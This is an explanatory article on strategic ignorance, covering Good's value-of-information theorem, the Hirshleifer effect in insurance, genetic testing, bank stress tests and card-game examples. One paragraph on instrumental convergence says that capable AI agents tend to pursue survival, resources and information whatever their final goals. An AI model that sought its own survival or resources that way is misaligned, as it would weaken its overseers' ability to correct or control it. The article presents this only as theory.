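# Strategic ignorance and cases where knowing more makes an agent worse off

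## Why free information should never hurt a lone decision-maker

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to learn something that is free to learn, because of how other people, or one's own later self, would act if one knew it. In the used-car trade, for example, buyers know that a dealer can tell the good cars on the lot from the bad ones. Many stay away because they fear paying a good car's price for a bad one. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market failure in 1970. Dealers usually respond with certificates and warranties, which bring the customers' knowledge closer to their own. Wheeler points out in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that dealers could also solve the problem by becoming as ignorant as the customers.

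A basic result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, makes it surprising that an agent could benefit from knowing less. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by taking free information before it chooses. His proof depends on several conditions, including that the agent is, in effect, the only decision-maker.

### What information is worth

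The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the best choice with it, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. An expected payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, where payoffs are measured in utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome.

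Suppose an agent can take a safe option that pays 40 or a risky one that pays 100 or 0 with equal chance. The risky option has an expected payoff of 50, so an agent that knows nothing more will choose it. Now suppose the agent can find out beforehand how the risky option will turn out. It will take the risky option if that will pay 100 and the safe option otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 70. The information is therefore worth 20.

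The whole gain of 20 comes from the bad news. An agent that hears good news does what it would have done anyway, while an agent that hears bad news gets 40 instead of nothing. Information of this kind has value only when it changes a choice. If a forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, the risky option is worth 80 after a good forecast and 20 after a bad one. The agent therefore switches to the safe option after a bad forecast, which makes the decision worth 60 on average, 10 more than without the forecast. If the forecast is right only 55 per cent of the time, the risky option is still worth 45 after a bad forecast, so the agent chooses it either way and the forecast adds nothing.

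Even the good forecast sometimes does harm. One time in ten, the agent will turn down a risky option that would have paid 100, because the forecast was wrong. This is compatible with Good's theorem. Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that looking is better only in expectation, given what the agent believes before it looks.

### The proof

Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the standard theory of expected utility, had already given the argument in words. An agent can still do anything after making an observation that it could have done without it, because, in the phrase Wheeler quotes, "the person is free to ignore the observation".

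The symbols make the same point more exactly. Write P(h) for the agent's probability that the world is in state h, and U(a, h) for the payoff of act a in that state. If the agent chooses now, it takes the act with the best average, and its choice is worth

V(now) = maxₐ Σₕ P(h) · U(a, h)

Now suppose that it looks first and sees result e. Its probability for each state becomes P(h | e), the probability of h given e, and it picks the act that is best by these new numbers. It does not know in advance which result it will see, so the value of looking is an average over the results:

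V(look) = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) · U(a, h)

The two formulas look different, but the rules of probability bring them together. The agent's present probability for a state is the average of the probabilities it might end up with: P(h) = Σₑ P(e) · P(h | e). Putting this into the first formula gives

V(now) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · Σₕ P(h | e) · U(a, h)

The two values now differ only in the order of "take the best" and "take the average". An agent that chooses now must pick a single act, a*, for every possible result. An agent that looks can choose a different act for each result, and a* is always one of its options. It therefore does at least as well as a* for each result, and so also on average. Hence V(look) ≥ V(now), and the value of information cannot be negative. It is zero exactly when some single act is best whatever the result. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, reduces the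 proof to the arithmetical fact that the maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima.

Ahmed and Salow compare the possible results of looking to the states of the US. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that works best there. The tailored scheme does at least as well as the uniform one in every state, so it must do at least as well in total.

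Skyrms graphs the theorem for a general case in *The Value of Knowledge*, and the graph is easy to adapt to the choice between 40 and the gamble. Let p be the probability that the risky option pays 100. The best uninformed choice is worth 40 for any p up to 0.4 and 100p above that, so its line is flat and then slopes upwards. The informed choice is worth 40 + 60p, a straight line that joins the two ends of the first. The gap between the lines is the value of information. It is 20 at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 24 at p = 0.4, where the uninformed agent is indifferent between the two options. The gap closes at p = 0 and p = 1, because the agent already knows what will happen.

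Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. If a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence, then a racehorse's chance of winning given a little evidence and its chance given a lot are both correct, and it is unclear why a gambler should prefer the second. Good replied that bets based on the second have the higher expected payoff. He was not the first to see this. Savage had his own version, and Frank Ramsey wrote a two-page note on it in the 1920s that he left unpublished. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, also finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician.

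### What the proof takes for granted

Good's theorem requires the information to be true and to be free in time and lost opportunities as well as money. It therefore gives nobody a reason to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, an example from Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*. The truth requirement can be met even when the source is lying. When a stranger at the racetrack recommends a horse, the gambler learns only that the stranger recommended it, and a gambler who allows for lies loses nothing by listening. The agent must also have the same options, with the same payoffs, after getting the information as before.

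Looking must not change the facts, because both formulas use the same P(h). Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and is sure that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Decision theorists call this act-state dependence, meaning that the act of looking changes how likely the relevant facts are. Schwarz traces the problem to the formula for V(look), which weights the possible results by P(e), the agent's probabilities before it has decided whether to look. Those weights are wrong if the decision itself changes how likely the results are.

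Three more conditions concern the agent itself. Its aims must stay fixed, since the proof uses one U throughout. It must update by conditionalisation, which means that after learning e, its new probability for each h is its old P(h | e). Skyrms and Neth both observe that the agent must also be certain in advance that it will update this way and then choose accordingly. An agent that suspects itself of the gambler's fallacy may have reason to refuse a free fact, even if it never commits the fallacy. Finally, knowing something must be neither good nor bad in itself. A reader who learns the murderer's name loses the pleasure of the crime novel, and a patient may dread a diagnosis regardless of what can be done about it. Both have good but non-strategic reasons to avoid the information.

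Philosophers dispute whether this list is complete. Wheeler argues that a lone agent can rationally decline free information if its probabilities are ranges instead of exact numbers. Ahmed and Salow offer a counterexample in which someone glances at an unmarked clock and cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance has provided. Neither argument applies to an agent with exact probabilities and clear-cut evidence, which is the case Good had in mind.

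The argument applies only when the agent who decides whether to gather information is also the one who later makes the choice. Neth, citing a 1974 paper by Good, notes that it does not work for someone deciding whether another person should learn more before choosing. The other person may have different beliefs or goals, and may use the information in ways the first person would regret.

### When other people respond

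The remaining condition is that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Strictly speaking, this is a case of the rule that looking must not change the facts, since other people's actions are among the facts, but it fails so often and in such varied ways that it needs separate treatment. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) cite games with a first-mover advantage, where the second mover loses by seeing the first one's move. They also prove that in almost any game, some small change in the set-up would give a player more information and a lower payoff, unless one restricts in advance which changes are allowed.

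A game by the economist Martin Osborne, which Wheeler retells, shows how the loss happens. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 2 has a moderate option and two extreme ones, and each extreme is right in only one state. Player 1 can either trust Player 2 or play safe. If Player 1 trusts, the moderate option gives each player a payoff of 2, the right extreme gives Player 2 a payoff of 3 and Player 1 nothing, and the wrong extreme gives both nothing. If Player 1 plays safe, he gets 1 regardless, and each of Player 2's payoffs is at most half what it would have been with trust.

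When neither player knows the state, choosing an extreme option is a guess, worth 1.5 on average to Player 2 if Player 1 trusts her. The moderate option is worth 2, so she chooses it, Player 1 can predict this, and both receive 2. If Player 2 is told the state and Player 1 knows this, she will choose the correct extreme option. Player 1 foresees this and plays safe, which leaves Player 2 with at most 1.5. Savage's argument fails here because Player 1 has no reason to believe that Player 2 will ignore what she has learned, even though she is free to.

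Several distinctions turn on small changes to this story:

- Learning is overt if the other parties know that it has happened, and covert if they do not. A bidder who opens a rival's letter in front of the rival learns overtly, and one who steams it open at home learns covertly. If Player 2 learned the state covertly, Player 1 would go on trusting her and she would get 3.
- Public information reaches everyone at once, like a weather forecast on the radio. Private information reaches one party only, like a doctor's report to a patient. A public announcement of the state would hurt Player 2 as much as private information that she is known to have, since Player 1 would again expect her to use it.
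- A commitment is a limit on one's own future choices that others can see and rely on, such as a signed contract that forbids a seller to give discounts. If Player 2 could commit herself to the moderate option, she could learn the state openly and still get 2.

Player 2 has no way to promise that she will not exploit the state of the world. Her ignorance serves as a commitment because she cannot exploit a state she does not know.

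These exceptions bear on instrumental convergence, the claim that capable AI agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as survival, resources and better information. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made the best-known arguments for it. Good's theorem supports the part about information, because the proof works for any fixed U, whatever the agent wants. When a condition of the theorem fails, the theorem no longer supports that part, and a capable agent may do better not to learn a fact even when it is free.

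| What the proof needs | Cases that break it |
|---|---|
| The information is true and costs nothing | Reading every review before a small purchase |
| Looking does not change the facts | Costello's match; a box whose contents depend on a prediction of whether the agent will look inside |
| Nobody else responds | Akerlof's used cars; Osborne's game; news of a loss that arrives before people can insure against it; bargaining; races between rival AI developers |
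| The agent's aims stay fixed | An experience that changes what a person wants |
| The agent updates by conditionalisation, and is certain that it will | Fear of committing the gambler's fallacy; Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to cloud his judgement |
| Knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself | The spoiled crime novel; dread of a diagnosis |

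## Insurance and markets: news that arrives before people can share a risk

An insurance contract is a deal between people who do not yet know which of them will be unlucky. Once they know, the lucky ones have no reason to sign. The Hirshleifer effect is the loss people suffer when news settles a risk before they can insure against it or share it. It is named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Hatchondo (2005) writes in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* that Jacques Drèze had noticed the possibility earlier.

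### Hirshleifer's corn

Hirshleifer's model has one good, corn, and two dates. Everyone knows today's supply, but next year's depends on which of two states of the world occurs, such as good or bad weather. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A good-weather claim delivers one bushel if the weather is good and nothing otherwise, and a bad-weather claim does the reverse. Everyone will eventually see the weather, so the only advantage is in knowing it early. Hirshleifer calls this kind of information foreknowledge.

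Everybody in his main example is alike. Each person has 100 bushels today and will have 200 next year if the weather is good, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 if it is bad. Utility is the logarithm of today's corn plus the logarithm of next year's, so an extra bushel matters less to someone who already has plenty. Without any information, each person's expected utility is

ln 100 + 0.6 · ln 200 + 0.4 · ln 80 = 9.5370

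Identical people have nothing to trade, but at some prices they are content to keep what they have. A good-weather claim costs 0.3 bushels of today's corn and a bad-weather claim costs 0.5. The bad-weather claim costs more, even though bad weather is less likely, because corn will be scarcer if the weather is bad.

Now suppose one person secretly learns that the weather will be good. Her 80 bad-weather claims are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so she sells them for 40 bushels and spends the proceeds on 133.3 good-weather claims. This gives her 333.3 bushels next year instead of 200. Had she learned that the weather would be bad, she could have traded her good-weather claims for bad-weather ones and ended up with 200 bushels instead of 80. Before she learns the weather, the prospect of private news raises her expected utility to 10.2100.

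She can do better still by speculating. If she learns that the weather will be good, she puts everything she owns, including today's corn, into good-weather claims at 0.3 and then announces what she knows. The price rises to 0.5, which raises her wealth from 200 bushels to 333.3. Her expected utility is now 10.8830.

If everyone hears the forecast before trading, the price of the useful claim rises immediately, so nobody can profit from it. Everyone consumes what they would have consumed anyway, and expected utility returns to 9.5370.

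| Who learns the weather early | Corn today and next year, if good | Corn today and next year, if bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 and 200 | 100 and 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person, who adjusts her own holdings | 100 and 333.3 | 100 and 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who also speculates | 166.7 and 333.3 | 250 and 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone | 100 and 200 | 100 and 80 | 9.5370 |

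The gains are larger than the utility figures suggest. Private news is worth as much to its owner as having 40 per cent more corn at both dates, or 96 per cent more if the owner speculates on it. The total amount of corn is fixed, so the owner's entire gain comes from other people. Hirshleifer compares spending on such foreknowledge to mining gold for use as money, where the extra gold only raises prices and the community gains nothing from the effort.

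### Two farmers and a forecast

Public news is harmless in the corn example only because identical people have no risks to exchange. Suppose instead that two farmers have different land. One harvests 200 bushels in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, and the other harvests the reverse. Both kinds of year are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the logarithm of the number of bushels she ends up with. The total is 280 bushels either way, so if they agree in advance to split it equally, each gets 140 for certain.

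If a forecast arrives before they have agreed, the farmer who is due 200 bushels will refuse to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 200 or 80 bushels. The average is still 140, but a farmer with logarithmic utility values this gamble only as much as a certain √(200 × 80), or about 126.5 bushels. A free and perfectly accurate forecast thus leaves each farmer worse off by the equivalent of about 13.5 bushels.

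A farmer who learns that her harvest will be poor can ignore the news, but she needs her neighbour's agreement to share the risk, and a neighbour who has heard the same news will refuse. The forecast has removed one of her options, so Good's theorem, which assumes that information leaves the agent's options unchanged, does not apply.

Hirshleifer concluded that a whole community of risk-averse people in this position would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. The two farmers would each pay up to 13.5 bushels.

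Yet each of them would pay far more to be the only one to hear the forecast. Suppose each farmer stands for a large group of similar farmers, so that one person's trades do not move the market and wet-year and dry-year claims exchange one for one. A farmer who secretly learns that the year will be wet can swap all her dry-year claims for wet-year ones and end up with 280 bushels, and she can do the reverse if it will be dry. That is twice the 140 she could otherwise be sure of, so she would pay up to 140 bushels for the forecast. But if all the farmers buy it, nobody will take the other side of the trade, and each is left with a gamble worth 126.5 bushels, minus what she paid.

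Disagreement can even make people want public news that costs more than it is worth. Hirshleifer treats a horse race as research into which horse is fastest. Suppose the race costs $100 to run and the answer is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse will win might expect to make $90 from betting, so he would not pay for the race alone. Several such owners would pay for it together, although at most one of them is right. Hirshleifer thought this effect was probably stronger in practice than people's aversion to public news.

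Hirshleifer also used the model to question the usual case for patents, which is that inventors capture too little of the benefit they create. An inventor knows about the invention first and can profit by betting on how it will change prices. Eli Whitney earned little from his patent on the cotton gin, but he could have bought land suited to cotton before anyone else saw its value. Hirshleifer left open whether such profits would be enough to reward invention, because they have no fixed relation to an invention's usefulness.

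### Why the order of events matters

If the farmers sign their contract on Monday, a forecast released on Tuesday does no harm. The lucky farmer still has to hand over 60 bushels, and both end up with 140. Hatchondo quotes an earlier economist, Marshall, for the general result that news has no value in an exchange economy if people have insured against its impact beforehand, and that it is harmful if it arrives before they can.

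Hirshleifer himself thought it more realistic to assume that people trade before the news arrives. Markets are open most of the time, and today's prices already reflect what is publicly known. The effect is therefore a problem mainly where an early market is missing or where the news comes without warning. Hatchondo's example of news without warning comes from the US Federal Reserve, which normally announces interest-rate changes on dates published in advance but cut rates between meetings in January and April 2001. Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings and none before the two surprise cuts. If some of that trading is insurance against a rate change, the surprise cuts left people uninsured who would normally have been covered. The data cannot show how much of that trading was insurance and how much was speculation.

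Early news can also help people produce the right things. Hirshleifer adds a small investment to the corn example. Each person can give up one bushel today to get 2.5 more next year, but has to choose in advance whether the extra corn will come in good weather or in bad. Without a forecast, everyone chooses bad weather, because bad-weather claims fetch a higher price. A public forecast of good weather makes everyone switch, so they get extra corn they would otherwise have missed.

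The gain from a public forecast is small compared with what one person could make from having the same forecast privately. In Hirshleifer's example, the public forecast is worth about 0.4 per cent more corn at both dates, while the private one is still worth about 40 per cent more. Private knowledge does not improve the investment. Someone who secretly knows that the weather will be good still invests for bad weather, because she can sell her claims on bad-weather corn, which she knows are worthless, to people who don't know.

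If the forecast comes before the two farmers sign the contract, better planting has to make up for the lost insurance. Their harvests would have to rise by about 11 per cent in both kinds of year to bring the value of the gamble back up to 140. If they can sign first, hear the forecast and then plant, they keep the insurance and get the better harvest too. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models both effects together. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but weakens their ability to insure one another. When market insurance works better than self-protection, even free and precise information is undesirable.

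Information can also make it easier to share risk. In Hatchondo's own model, poorer people are less able to bear risk, so they ought to sell risky shares to richer people. But a person who has had bad luck infers that many others have too, and that shares are cheap because people need to sell. She is therefore more optimistic about the shares than a rich person who sees the same price, and less willing to sell them. Better information narrows this disagreement, and in some versions of the model the benefit outweighs the Hirshleifer effect, leaving people better off.

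### Genetic tests

The model applies naturally to genetic risk because nobody can buy insurance before receiving their genes, whereas the farmers could have signed a contract before the forecast. People can still pool the risk while neither they nor insurers know who carries dangerous genes. Friedman, in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*, argues that inventing a test could make the risk of being born with a bad heart uninsurable, as the risk of being born poor already is.

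Suppose a policy pays $100,000 to anyone who develops a certain disease. One person in ten has a 32 per cent chance of getting it, and everyone else has a 2 per cent chance. The average risk is 5 per cent, so as long as nobody can tell the groups apart, an insurer can cover its costs by charging everyone $5,000.

If a test identifies the unlucky tenth and insurers can see the results, the policy costs that group $32,000 and everyone else $2,000. People can still insure against getting the disease, but they can no longer insure against being in the unlucky tenth. Someone who has not yet taken the test faces the same problem as the farmers. The test is worth taking only if the result is useful in some other way, such as allowing earlier treatment.

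Some people refuse tests for this reason. Hatchondo cites a survey by Lerman and colleagues of people whose relatives had hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to a BRCA1 gene mutation. The researchers offered them a free test for the mutation, and 57 per cent declined. One reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance. Others may have dreaded the result, which would not be strategic ignorance, so at most 57 per cent of those offered the test declined it for strategic reasons.

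US federal law now bars health insurers from using genetic information, but Klitzman (2018) explains in *Ethics, Insurance Pricing, Genetics, and Big Data* that the ban does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Where a ban applies, people can learn their results and keep them private, which removes the reason to avoid the test. Hoy and Polborn (1998) show in *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market* that people have an incentive to find out their risk if insurers cannot see whether they have.

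Private results cause a different problem, called adverse selection, in which the people most eager to buy insurance are also the most likely to claim. In the example, people with a bad result will gladly pay $5,000 for the policy. Many people with a good result will decide that $5,000 is too much for cover that costs the insurer $2,000 on average. As they leave, the premium has to rise, and more of them leave. Akerlof's used-car market has the same problem, except that there the sellers know more than the buyers.

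The insurer cannot tell a cautious customer from one who has seen a bad result, so it has to be suspicious of anyone who wants cover. This also hurts people who have never taken a test, because they cannot prove it. If all the low-risk customers leave, the premium rises to $32,000. The ban then helps nobody and makes most people worse off, because high-risk people pay what they would have paid if the results had been public, and low-risk people have no insurance.

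Whether this happens in practice depends on how well genes predict disease. Earlier studies mostly looked at single-gene disorders or a handful of variants, and often concluded that tests would cause little adverse selection. In *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024) studied polygenic indexes, which add up the small effects of a million or more variants. They used genetic and health records from nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank to model critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a customer is diagnosed with a listed disease.

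Their measure is the implicit tax. It compares the risk of the average buyer with the risk of someone who is only just willing to buy, and so shows roughly how far above her own expected cost that person has to pay. The figures here are for a policy that covers several diseases, sold to men whom insurers regard as standard risks:

- When customers know only what insurers know, the implicit tax is about 9 per cent.
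- When customers also know their current genetic predictions, it is 31 per cent, which is similar to the level in markets that have survived.
- With the more accurate predictions that the researchers expect in future, it is somewhere between 54 and 244 per cent. Other insurance markets have collapsed at such levels.

These figures assume that every customer has seen a genetic prediction. Most people have not, which may be why the market is still growing. But Azevedo and colleagues find high levels of selection with future predictions even if only half of customers have them. People also seem to act on what they learn. Azevedo and colleagues cite a study in which carriers of the variant that causes Huntington's disease were five times as likely to own long-term care insurance.

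### Bank stress tests

Banks insure one another too, for example by holding deposits at other banks that they can withdraw when they are short of cash. A regulator that knows which banks are weak can undermine these arrangements by publishing their names. Regulators face this problem when they decide whether to publish the results of stress tests, which estimate how well each bank would survive a severe recession.

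Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, ask how much a regulator should reveal about banks. In a simple version of their model, a bank suffers an extra loss if its assets turn out to be worth less than 1, perhaps because its depositors panic. The regulator knows what each bank's assets are worth on average, but the bank itself does not. The actual value also depends on luck.

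Suppose five banks have assets worth 1.6 on average and five have assets worth 0.5, so the average across all ten is 1.05. If nobody knows which banks are which, each can exchange its risky assets for a sure 1.05, and all ten are safe. If the regulator reveals which banks are weak, nobody will make this exchange with them, and only the five strong banks are safe.

In a crisis, the strong banks' assets might be worth only 1.2. The average across all ten banks is then 0.85, so pooling them protects none. Full disclosure would let the five strong banks insure one another. But the regulator can do better by putting the five strong banks and two weak ones on a single list, without saying which are which. Their assets average exactly 1, so all seven are safe.

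Goldstein and Leitner therefore recommend no disclosure in normal times and partial disclosure in bad times. The case for withholding information is weaker if banks know their own condition, because strong banks may then refuse to pool with the rest unless the regulator reveals more. Supporters of disclosure also argue that published results help investors avoid reckless banks and make it harder for regulators to hide a problem, benefits that this model leaves out.

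What the regulator discloses also matters. Lenders learn from market prices, which contain information from many traders. In the model in *Good disclosure, bad disclosure* (Goldstein and Yang, 2019), a public announcement leads traders to rely less on their own information about the same subject, so prices reveal less about it. If prices were a good source, lenders can end up knowing less than before. Lenders often have a fair idea of the quality of a bank's loans but not of its exposure to other banks. Publishing results about loans is therefore safe, because lenders can still learn about the exposure from prices, whereas publishing results about the exposure itself may leave them knowing less about it.

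On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes meant to make its stress test more transparent. The board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the test's scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Goldstein and Leitner's argument is about revealing which banks are weak, so it does not count directly against inviting comment on how the test works.

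### Do traders gather too much information?

In Hirshleifer's example, one person with private news always gains at other people's expense. Newer models don't always give this result. *Despite Absolute Information Advantages, All Investors Incur Welfare Loss* (2024) models a market in which some investors know more than others. When the better-informed group is small, both groups end up worse off than if nobody had traded.

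Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, find that traders may gather too much or too little information, for reasons unrelated to lost insurance. Traders in their model pay for private, imperfect information about an asset and then submit orders that depend on its price. Trading on this information makes the price more informative for everyone, but traders get no reward for that, so they tend to respond too weakly to what they learn. The errors in their information also move the price and misallocate assets among traders. They ignore this harm, which makes them respond too strongly, and either effect can be the larger one.

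This makes the problem hard to correct. A flat tax on transactions, which the economist James Tobin proposed to curb speculation, can make matters worse because it changes how traders respond to prices but not how much private information they gather or how much they rely on it. Pavan and his co-authors show that, in general, no tax based only on prices and each trader's own volume can correct both how traders gather information and how they use it. A government could correct both if it could verify what traders spend on information, or if it made the tax depend on total trading volume.

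## A card game in which seeing the card costs both players

The two farmers lost from an early forecast because it removed a trade that both wanted to make. Information can also do harm when there is nothing to trade or insure. Auster and Dana describe a game in which two players guess the colour of a face-down card, which is equally likely to be red or black. The first player, Anna, names a colour aloud. The second, Ben, hears her guess and then names a colour, and they turn the card over. If both are right, each gets 1. If only one is right, that player gets 50. A player who guesses wrong gets nothing.

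### Three ways to play

Suppose first that neither player has seen the card. Whatever colour Anna names, she is right half the time. If Ben copies her, he gets 1 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, an average of 0.5. If he names the other colour, he gets 50 when she is wrong, an average of 25, so he does that. Anna can predict this, but both colours are equally good for her. She also wins 50 half the time, so each player expects 25. Neither could do better by changing only their own strategy, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

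Now suppose that Anna looks at the card while Ben watches. If she names the true colour, she gets 1 if Ben copies her and 50 if he doesn't. If she names the wrong colour, she gets nothing whatever he does. She therefore names the true colour. Ben can work this out, so he copies her and gets 1 instead of nothing. This is the game's only equilibrium, and each player ends up with 1.

As in Osborne's game, a promise to ignore the information would not help. Once Anna has seen a red card, she always does better by saying "red", and she does best if Ben trusted her promise.

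Finally, suppose Anna looks secretly. She names the true colour, and Ben, who thinks she is guessing, names the other one. Anna gets 50 and Ben gets nothing. This is not an equilibrium of a game that both players understand, since Ben is mistaken about which game he is in, but each of them is making the best choice given what they believe.

If two right answers pay *a* each and a lone right answer pays a larger amount *b*, each player expects *b*/2 when nobody has looked and *a* when Anna has looked openly. Her looking therefore hurts both players if *b* is more than twice *a*. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) credits an earlier version of the game to Bassan and colleagues, with payoffs of 2 and 6. In that version, each player expects 3 if neither has seen the card and gets 2 if both have. If a lone right answer paid only 3, seeing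 the card would raise each player's expected payoff from 1.5 to 2.

### Knowing, and having others know it

When Anna looks openly, she learns the colour and Ben learns that she knows it. The table separates these two effects by adding a case in which Ben wrongly thinks that Anna has looked.

| | Ben thinks she has not looked, so he names the other colour | Ben thinks she has looked, so he copies her |
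|---|---|---|
| Anna has not looked | Anna 25, Ben 25 | Anna 0.5, Ben 0.5 |
| Anna has looked | Anna 50, Ben 0 | Anna 1, Ben 1 |

Seeing the card doubles Anna's payoff, whatever Ben thinks. But Ben's belief that she has seen it lowers her payoff, even if the belief is false. She therefore does worst when she has not looked and Ben thinks she has.

The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld attributes the loss to act-state dependence, since Anna's decision to look changes Ben's reply. If she stays ignorant, he is certain to name the other colour, and if she looks openly, he is certain to copy her. Good's theorem still holds for any fixed reply. Seeing the card is worth 25 to Anna if Ben will name the other colour and 0.5 if he will copy her. But the change in his reply lowers her expected payoff by 49, which outweighs the 25 she would have gained from seeing the card and leaves her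 with a loss of 24.

The idea is old in decision analysis. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that an experiment on nature may also change how competitors behave. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, explains Player 2's loss in Osborne's game the same way, and observes that the effect on the opponent disappears if Player 2 learns the state covertly.

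### Why covert information cannot hurt

The usual way to show that information can hurt is to compare two games, such as one in which everybody knows that Anna has not seen the card and another in which everybody knows that she has. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that both possibilities should be parts of one larger game. He proved that in such a game, a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information improves. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, describe such an improvement as extra information "of which his rivals are not aware".

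Rivals cannot react to something they cannot detect, so the player can treat their strategies as fixed, and Good's theorem applies again.

Let *q* be the probability that Anna has seen the card, and suppose that Ben knows *q* but not whether she has looked. If she tosses a coin whenever she hasn't seen the card, the colour she names is right with probability (1 + *q*)/2. Copying her is worth (1 + *q*)/2 to Ben, and naming the other colour is worth 25(1 − *q*), so he copies her only if *q* is above 49/51, or about 96 per cent. Below that level, Anna gets 50 if she has seen the card and expects 25 if she hasn't. Above it, those figures fall to 1 and 0.5. For any given *q*, she is better off having seen the card, as Neyman's theorem requires.

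The theorem compares a player who knows with one who doesn't while holding other people's suspicions fixed, so it does not imply that Anna gains from being able to look in secret. She may still lose badly if Ben becomes more suspicious. Suppose he knows that she can peek for free without his noticing. Peeking is better for her whether he copies her or not, so he will assume that she has done it. He copies her and each gets 1, as if she had looked in front of him. Anna would therefore prefer to wear a blindfold that Ben could see.

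Amir and Lazzati extend the result on covert learning to some games with imperfect information, such as competition between firms that set prices without knowing how strong demand will be. A firm's signal about demand also helps it predict what its rivals will charge, since they have signals of their own. Covertly obtaining more accurate signals never lowers a firm's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of the signals. The assumption of covert learning fits cases where rivals cannot verify what a firm knows and have little time to find out before acting.

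Liu found an exception that parallels Wheeler's argument about lone agents with ranges of probabilities. In Liu's second example, a player with such ranges judges each option by its worst expected payoff and prefers to know less, even if the opponent will never find out. The cause is dilation, in which learning a fact widens the range of probabilities for some event. The exception concerns how that player handles uncertainty, so it does not affect Neyman's theorem for players with exact probabilities.

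### How open information can hurt

Information that others know you have does not always hurt you, because it may change their behaviour for better or worse. If Ben alone looks at the card and Anna sees him do it, his expected payoff rises from 25 to 25.5, because he gets 1 when she guesses right and 50 when she guesses wrong. Anna's expected payoff falls from 25 to 0.5.

If both players can look at the card, Ben's small gain from looking leaves them both worse off. Suppose they decide at the same moment whether to look, and each then sees what the other has done. Ben gains by looking if Anna does not. But if he looks, she does better by looking too, because she then gets 1 instead of 0.5. The only equilibrium outcome is 1 each, although each would get 25 if neither looked. If Ben instead had to decide first, with Anna watching, he would not look, because Anna would then have no reason to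 look either.

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study an outsider, whom they call a maven, who knows something relevant to a game but does not play in it. They examine which outcomes the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. A maven who knows the colour of the card could leave Anna and Ben with 1 each by announcing it. If they took this threat seriously, each would pay up to 24 to prevent it, or 48 between them. A secret tip would be worth only 25 to Anna, so the maven could earn more by keeping quiet than by selling the information. Hirshleifer similarly imagined a community paying an outsider for silence.

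Partial information can leave people worse off than no information, even when full information would help them. In *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026), two investors choose between two firms, only one of which will succeed. In one workable version of the payoffs, an investor who backs the successful firm alone gets 1, and if both back it, each gets 0.5. With no information, each investor picks a firm at random and expects 0.375. If both learn which firm will succeed, both choose it and each gets 0.5. But if both hear a forecast that is right two-thirds of the time, both follow it and each expects only about 0.333, because they lose more by crowding into the same firm than they gain from choosing the better one. With these payoffs, a shared forecast harms both investors unless it is right at least three-quarters of the time.

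The economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull call a loss of this general kind a knowledge curse. As Fleischman (2024) reports in *The 'knowledge curse'*, a scientific discovery in their model can create a new option that tempts each player to act against the common interest, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the options stay the same. In their other result, which is closer to the card game, a discovery that adds no options and only improves the players' understanding of the payoffs can also leave them worse off.

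### Games in which information is safe

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove for a broad class of these games that more information cannot hurt the player who receives it, even if the opponent knows about it. A short argument shows why. Each player in such a game has a payoff that she can secure on average even if her opponent knows her strategy and does his worst:

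value = max over her strategies of (min over his strategies of her expected payoff)

Information gives her new strategies and removes none of the old ones, so the maximum cannot fall. The opponent's reaction cannot lower it either, because the calculation already assumes his most harmful reaction.

The card game becomes zero-sum if a player who is wrong alone pays 50 to the one who is right, and nobody pays otherwise. Without information, each player expects 0. If Anna looks openly, Ben copies her and each still gets 0. Copying her removes her advantage but cannot make her worse off than before.

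Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel build on a test by Pęski for games with finitely many possibilities. Under this test, a new distribution of information is at least as good for Anna as an old one in every zero-sum game if and only if the two can be made identical by adding noise to what Anna knows under the new one and to what her opponent knows under the old one. In other words, the change must not take useful information away from Anna or give any to her opponent.

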